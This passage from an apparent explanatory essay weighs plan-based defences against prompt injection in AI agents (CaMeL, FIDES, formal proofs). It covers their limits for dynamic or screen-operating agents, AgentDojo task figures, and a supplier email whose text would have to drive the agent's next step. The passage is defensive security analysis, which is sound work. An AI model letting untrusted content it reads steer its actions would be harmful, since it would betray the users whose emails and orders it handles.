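For actions and data flows, these designs make prompt injection similar to older web security problems. The attacker's wording no longer matters because the interpreter's checks don't use it. A loose policy is a fault like a missing access check, and developers can test for it in the same way. Dongol's proofs go further than the verification most web applications receive, but they cover a model of the software and assume, among other things, that the interpreter itself has no faults.

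The objection to these designs is that they work only when somebody can plan the task before reading anything. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that complex work needs plans and policies that change along the way, and accepts that untrusted data can then influence both. Dongol's method does not apply to agents whose model chooses every step, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, and prefer to build narrower ones.

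That excludes more work in some jobs than in others. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 42.9% of its Slack tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks. Researchers invented these tasks, so the shares are only a rough guide to work at a real company. Operating a computer through its screen is harder to plan for. On such tasks, Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and its plans were about four times as long as those for AgentDojo.

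Most of the company's questions follow the same plan of searching, reading and answering. CaMeL or FIDES could handle them with little loss but would also prevent little harm, since an assistant that only answers does most of its harm when people believe something false. The designs become worth their drawbacks when the assistant can send emails and change orders. Even then, some requests won't fit. If a supplier writes that a part is no longer made and suggests another at a different price, no plan made before the email arrived covers the case, and the next step would have to depend on the supplier's text, so a buyer has to read the email.
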